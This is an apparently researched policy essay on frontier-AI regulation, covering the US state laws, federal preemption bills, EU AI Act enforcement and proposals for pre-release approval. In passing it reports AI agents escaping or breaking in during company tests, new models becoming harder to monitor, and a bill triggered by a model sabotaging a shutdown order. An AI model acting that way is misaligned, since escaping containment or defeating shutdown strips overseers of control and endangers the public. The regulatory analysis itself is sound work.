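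The criticism seems right, because SB 53 provides much less of the "verify" half of the Carnegie formula than the "trust" half. The law prohibits publishing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but its text gives officials no power to inspect a company or test a model. An official who doubts a risk assessment may have only the company's summary to go on.

New York's RAISE bill would originally have required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators removed the requirement. The final act creates a dedicated office that developers pay for and that has the power to write rules. The office can add reporting requirements as it learns more, so New York will not need a new statute for every improvement.

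Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with experience of frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

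The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is an advantage over the White House accord, whose signatories can keep their auditors' findings private.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could therefore catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but has no clear mandate to object that a test was too easy. A cautious company with a demanding framework could even receive a worse report than a careless one with a vague framework. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have spent decades developing these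 for financial statements, but such standards barely exist for frontier models, so the first audits will probably depend heavily on who carries them out.

### What disclosure cannot do

A company can comply with all three laws and still release a dangerous model. It must publish its transparency report at or before launch, so it could disclose an alarming test result and release the model the same day. No official has to read the report first, and none of these laws lets an official delay the release because of what the report contains.

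Legislators considered stronger versions. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a way to shut models down and imposed strict liability on developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The 2025 version of the RAISE bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act dropped that prohibition, so a company may lawfully release a model even after reaching that conclusion.

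New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles a gate. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but includes nothing about what the model can do. In New York, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

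The other penalties are small too. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company that could owe it. New York had planned maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If a delay would cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, the fine alone won't be enough to make it wait.

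Supporters of disclosure reply that companies face more pressure from the market and the courts than from fines. Customers can read the transparency reports, insurers can raise premiums, and lawyers can use a broken safety promise as evidence if someone is harmed. This is plausible for a company with large corporate customers and a reputation to lose. It seems less plausible for a developer whose customers mostly want the cheapest capable model, or for one that publishes its model weights and has no continuing relationship with its users.

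Disclosure can therefore be a useful first stage, but only if legislators read the reports and act on them. Otherwise, the public learns more about the risks while companies release the same systems. Any serious incident would also have to be small enough, or unfold slowly enough, for governments to learn from it in time.

### The cost of several rulebooks

Technology companies object more to the prospect of fifty different state versions of these laws than to their content. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a time when American competitiveness depends on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Even small differences cost money, because a developer has to track each state's reporting deadline, file with different offices and ask lawyers whether a new audit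 rule in one state affects a disclosure in another.

Another argument concerns democracy. A frontier model is roughly the same product everywhere, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for the whole country, and Texans who dislike California's choices cannot vote against the legislators who made them.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated in November 2025 that replacing state AI laws with a federal standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. But about $561 billion of that, or 93.5 per cent, is extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

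The estimate holds only if state laws slow adoption considerably, a federal law undoes that, and the extra adoption raises productivity and taxable income. Wagener used the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. He also counted all state AI laws, which cover far more than frontier safety. Legislatures enacted 131 of them in 2025. A rule about AI in hiring could well make an employer hesitate to buy a product, but a dentist in Ohio seems much less likely to put off using a chatbot because its developer had to publish a safety framework in California. The estimate also predates the Illinois law and the final terms of New York's. It is therefore very weak evidence about whether these three laws are worth their cost.

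The states first reply that their frontier laws hardly form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes one "core regulatory template" in all three, whereas Levi and colleagues, writing about the same law for another firm, see an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share thresholds and a definition of an incident, but Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call some of New York's other provisions a "marked departure" from California's. A developer could handle most of the differences by following the strictest rules, reporting within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred and arranging the audit Illinois requires.

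The states have also prepared for a federal law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, so that developers can comply with the federal rule instead. New York's office may do the same but asks for copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its whole act, provided the regime includes independent audits at least as demanding as its own. These provisions would spare developers duplicate paperwork, but only once the federal government has comparable rules.

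Congress has not passed a frontier-safety law, and that is the states' main political argument for passing their own. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he made the partisan complaint that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald.

California and Illinois evidently do accept the case for a single rulebook over a patchwork of local laws. SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois similarly reserves this area of regulation to the state.

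### The administration's campaign against state laws

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a "floor", which lets states demand more, or a "ceiling", which stops them from going further. It has refused the broadest form of preemption, a ban on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported, but that attempt failed too.

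Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, ordering the Attorney General to form a team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. States whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" could also lose some of their money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

The order does not itself cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to do so. EPIC objected similarly in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are already preempted if they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Butler's position looks strong, because preemption needs a basis in federal law and Congress has not enacted a scheme for frontier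 models. Courts have not settled the matter, and Colorado replaced its broad AI act with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which used the same thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53. It added child-protection plans for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

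It is hard to prove that the letter killed the bill, because many bills fail for several reasons. In the letter, the White House rejected a bill whose core was close to California's modest law, rather than asking Utah to drop the chatbot rules or weaken the right to sue. That suggests it objected to almost any state frontier law. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, so his work on AI evidently did not ruin him with his party's voters.

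### From the three-year freeze to a federal floor

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would bar states from regulating how developers build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use the models. In return, large developers would face federal duties that were in some ways stricter than any state's. Licensed auditors would check them every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Incident reports would be due within 15 days, the same deadline as California's but longer than New York's or Illinois's, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections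 for Three Years* (2026).

The sponsors described this as a compromise, but its effect on existing laws was unclear. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the freeze and predicted that companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court.

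Another problem with the trade was that the audit and transparency duties would expire after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. If it did not, the country could be left with no federal rules and with state laws that had not changed during three years of rapid progress in AI.

The two sponsors then split their draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the one for frontier models, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

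The bill also goes beyond disclosure by letting a federal official, the Secretary, restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day. The same section would bar federal bodies from restricting a frontier model on those grounds in any other way.

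The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause was narrower than the June freeze because it left general laws and child-protection rules alone. But even if the word "new" exempted existing laws, states probably could not have strengthened them.

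Trahan changed her position after the midterm elections. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version in which Section 9(b) would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but leave stricter ones in force. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

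A floor may be hard to apply. Illinois requires a yearly audit and makes the company publish a redacted report. Suppose a federal law required two audits a year but kept the reports confidential. A court would have to decide whether the Illinois rule was "more protective", and reasonable judges could disagree. A floor would also give the industry little of what it wants, because companies would still have to follow every stricter state law.

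### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers unless it passes in the next few weeks. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, which now looks very optimistic.

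A Democratic House could pass a federal floor without any Republican votes. The Senate is harder, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate if opponents try to block them. Even if all 56 Democrats supported the bill, they would need four Republicans. That seems achievable for some version of the bill, since Republicans as well as Democrats have sponsored rules for frontier AI, and most of the Senate voted against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But some of those senators may only have wanted to protect their own states' powers, and may not support federal audits.

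The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor that left every stricter state law standing would not provide one. If he vetoed it, Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Few Republicans have an obvious reason to defy him on an issue that most of their voters probably do not rank first. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily for more than half of voters, but that figure combines people who fear rogue models with people who dislike what data centres do to their electricity bills.

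Trump might well sign a ceiling, but Democratic leaders control what reaches a vote and have little reason to give up state laws that their governors support. They might agree to a ceiling in exchange for strong federal audits and a real power to stop releases, roughly the bargain in the original FRONTIER Act. The Act's Democratic author has just moved away from that bargain, so it does not look like the starting point for 2027.

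The most likely federal law is probably a narrower one. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The six companies in the White House accord have accepted that turning their promises into law may make sense. Congress could require incident reports and audits and leave preemption for later. Or it could override state laws only where they directly conflict with the federal one, as Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed in a March 2026 draft, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Supporters could attach such a measure to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

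The states may not wait for Congress. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress delays, because more states will have different laws to defend. New York's act takes effect on 1 January, before the new Congress has held a hearing on the subject.

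## The case for binding conditions on access to a market

California could regulate several leading developers because they have their offices there. Most governments have no such companies on their territory, but they do have residents whom the developers want as customers. Supporters of binding market conditions think a state with few or no developers can still protect its residents by setting conditions for every company that sells to them, as states already do for cars and medicines.

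On this view, Europeans' protection should not depend on whether the US government prefers voluntary agreements. The same conditions would apply to all sellers, so Mistral AI in Paris would not face duties that its American and Chinese competitors could ignore when selling to the same customers. Developers would also have to show that they had dealt with a model's risks before selling it, whereas under liability law a victim has to prove harm afterwards.

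The European Union is the best test of binding conditions on market access, because a company would lose a great deal by leaving the EU market. A developer may follow EU rules everywhere (the Brussels effect) or launch late in Europe, but it can't lawfully sell there while ignoring the rules.

### When a model falls under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers established outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Selling access over the internet and offering the weights for download both count, wherever the servers are located.

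A developer must first determine whether its model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give useful information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

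The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission may hear of a model before training ends. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

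The European threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53 but all of the heavier duties under the Act. The EU therefore covers small companies with dangerous models, but it also burdens some whose models turn out to be harmless.

### The heavier duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four more duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks these providers must address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. American state laws leave out the last two.

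The article uses general terms, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that spells out what a developer should do. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies to those with systemic risk.

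| Duty in Article 55 | What the Code adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards | Outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff, with some exceptions |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the AI Office |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
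| Protect the model and its hardware | Specific security measures, such as multi-factor authentication |

Under the Code's incident rules, a signatory must also report the theft of model weights to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has misused the model or been hurt. The American state laws don't cover thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone.

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

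Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act. As Christoph explains, the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, and more detailed ones. But refusal may give a company room to argue. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them. Article 55 requires testing but does not specify who must do it. That requirement is in the Code, and Meta could reply that it never agreed to the Code.

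### Reaching a company outside the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why. Open-source providers are exempt unless their model poses a systemic risk.

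A representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but the Commission still may not be able to collect a fine. Google has offices, staff and advertising revenue across Europe, so the Commission could collect a fine from it fairly easily. A Chinese developer that publishes weights and has no European business could ignore both the fine and the duty to appoint a representative. The Commission could then act only against the channels through which Europeans get the model.

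### Powers and fines since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access, if necessary to the source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August and also cover a company's right to see the case file and answer preliminary findings.

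Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs people who can carry out such an evaluation. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

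A developer can put a model on sale when it chooses, without official approval, but takes the risk that the Commission will intervene later.

A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion.

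These sums are large enough to change a launch decision, unlike the $1 million a Californian court could impose. But the cap is less of a deterrent for companies that grow quickly. If the developer's turnover tripled to €60 billion this year, the maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1 per cent of this year's turnover.

The Commission also tends to fine well below its limits. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, so the total was less than 3 per cent of the maximum.

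### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name. It asked how they stopped people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release.

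A second set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Earlier in August, a few days after the powers took effect, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She feared that the Commission would spend its limited resources on hacking and loss of control and neglect fundamental rights. The August requests don't support this fear, since many were about an issue unrelated to the summer's headlines.

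The letters were mild. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv. The Commission has not needed to do so, since all the main companies had answered the safety questions by November, according to Virkkunen (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

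The Commission's other main concern has been the summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it by the end of July, and also voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

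The replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

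In four months the Commission has used the mildest of its powers many times, but it has not announced an evaluation, ordered any company to change or withdraw a model, or imposed a fine. Four months is a short time by its standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a decision in late 2028 about an incident from the summer of 2026 would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

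Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has at least obtained answers that no American official seems able to compel under the June order or the White House accord.

### What the Omnibus changed

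The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed one part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems are used in sensitive settings such as hiring, education and policing, or built into products such as medical devices. Much of this year's news about the Act concerned delays, but the EU has not suspended the whole law.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Companies whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start labelling AI-generated content, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Omnibus also banned, from that date, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit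 content without the consent of the person shown.

It did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them. The frontier rules took effect on schedule, a few weeks after the break-ins had made them more relevant. Critics who expect the EU to retreat under industry pressure can still fairly point to the rules that were delayed.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that providers build on their own models, such as a company's own chatbot, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines.

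### Staffing and self-reported evidence

In June Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Politis reported that by August the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027.

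That would bring the two units to about 111. Christoph notes that Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strict enforcement, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but both suggest that the office is too small today. A handful of officials can send thirty letters about copyright summaries, but would find it much harder to evaluate several frontier models at once. The developers they supervise can also offer the same specialists far higher salaries.

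The Commission can reply that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and can alert it to new risks, and that an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, advises it on testing. Supporters add that one small office in Brussels may still do better than 27 national regulators, some of which have been slow to enforce the EU's data-protection law. These are reasonable points, but Christoph warns that few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, so hiring outside experts only partly solves the problem.

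The office also depends on what companies know and choose to tell it. Virkkunen admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said it had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but did not have complete information, partly because companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the incident.

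In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter about this problem. According to Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to check, for instance, how much compute a company used and how its model performed in tests. Without such checks, a company could avoid the heavier duties by reporting that it used fewer than 10²⁵ operations in training when it used more.

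The Commission seems to accept the criticism. According to a September report in etailment, it is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself rather than rely only on providers' statements. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to reveal what a company has left out. Neither measure will help much until the office has the staff to follow up on what it learns.

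### Pressure from Washington

Most companies the Commission would investigate are American, and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them. He has threatened tariffs over a European fine on Google (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The Commission therefore has to weigh a fine on OpenAI against the risk that Washington could retaliate by targeting European exporters or Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer.

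This pressure could weaken the law even if its text stays the same. Officials could take longer over each case or accept vaguer commitments, and outsiders would struggle to tell political caution from ordinary procedure. For example, if the reported proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic slip from December to January, outsiders won't be able to tell from the delay alone which of the two caused it.

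The Commission's supporters have some evidence. The Commission fined Google in July although Trump had objected to such fines, and Google changed how it displays search results in September. The Commission also sent the first AI Act requests within about three weeks of being able to. The Act applies equally to Mistral and OpenAI, which makes the charge of discrimination harder to sustain, even if larger American companies will attract more attention. Virkkunen has pointed out that several US states are investigating too.

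Trade pressure would probably matter most if the Commission wanted to order a popular American model off the market. European businesses that had built their products on it would suffer at once and might side with the US government. A recall is therefore far less likely than a fine, except perhaps after a serious incident in Europe.

### Models that are not on the European market

The summer's break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority.

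The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that "development" would mean little if everything before launch were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest that officials could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on sale in Europe when the company ran the test, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.

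Models that a company uses only internally raise the same difficulty. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 that would bring these models under the Act. It also examines the objections, with particular attention to the complexity of the research exception. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the courts may eventually have to decide how far that exception goes.

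The Act is least useful when a company does not offer a model in Europe, even though someone could still use that model to attack a European hospital. The Commission can't recall a product that nobody sells there, or impose a turnover-based fine on a company that has not broken a European rule.

In June, Anthropic cut off access to two powerful models to comply with a US national-security order, and the EU found that it could do little in response. Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity that consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models (Bertuzzi, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026).

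Supporters of the Act can say that no product law could do better, and that the EU needs other tools for this problem, such as stronger cyber-defences and agreements with Washington. They can also argue that a market of 450 million people gives the EU some leverage in those negotiations. Virkkunen told Parliament in June that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Commission had its full powers. The Commission would still have to ask for access to a model that is not on the EU market. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model that spring, but had no European obligation to do so.

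## The case for government approval before release

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can sell a frontier model without asking anyone's permission. Supporters of government approval would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough before releasing it, as drug companies and aircraft makers already must with new products.

Supporters of approval before release worry mainly about harm that nobody can reverse. A government can't recall published weights or a pathogen that a model helped someone make, so if it waits for evidence from real use, that evidence may come too late. Supporters also think the developer should have to prove that a model is safe enough to release, because the developer knows the model best.

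### From a licensing proposal to draft laws

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) makes an early, detailed case for approval before release. It gives three reasons for treating frontier models differently from ordinary products: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make safeguards reliable once many people use a model, and models can spread quickly. Because penalties come only after the fact, it suggests that governments might require a licence to deploy such a model widely, and perhaps another to develop it.

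A development licence would cover the period before release, when thieves can steal a model and companies use it internally. The United States already regulates some research this way. Someone who builds an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

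Three years later, in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company had backed transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. After Mythos Preview, he concluded that the risks had arrived. He now wants mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He compares this to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, and says that the release of a model that fails the tests should be "blocked or reversed".

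Under most American proposals, an AI developer could release a model unless the government blocked it, whereas a drug company needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine. If the agency were understaffed or undecided, the model could therefore be released under these proposals but not under an approval rule.

The table compares five proposals on this point, using Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Advanced AI Framework from Anthropic (2026), WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

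| Proposal | What must happen before release | Grounds for stopping a model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | The developer must join an Energy Department testing programme | Failure to comply with the programme | The law itself bars deployment, with daily fines |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | No official decision | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A government agency, directly or through a court |
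| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No official decision | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No official decision | An incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown order or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No official decision | An imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |

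Only the 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to requiring approval before release. Even under that bill, a developer seems to meet the condition by taking part in the tests and giving officials what they request, whatever the results. OpenAI's proposal is weaker than Anthropic's framework because its evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

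The thresholds in Anthropic's October draft are hard to meet. A laboratory test might show that a model could help someone kill 50 people, but rarely that the killing was imminent. The government would therefore probably stop few models before launch. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the draft "lax" and objects that developers could pay their own evaluators.

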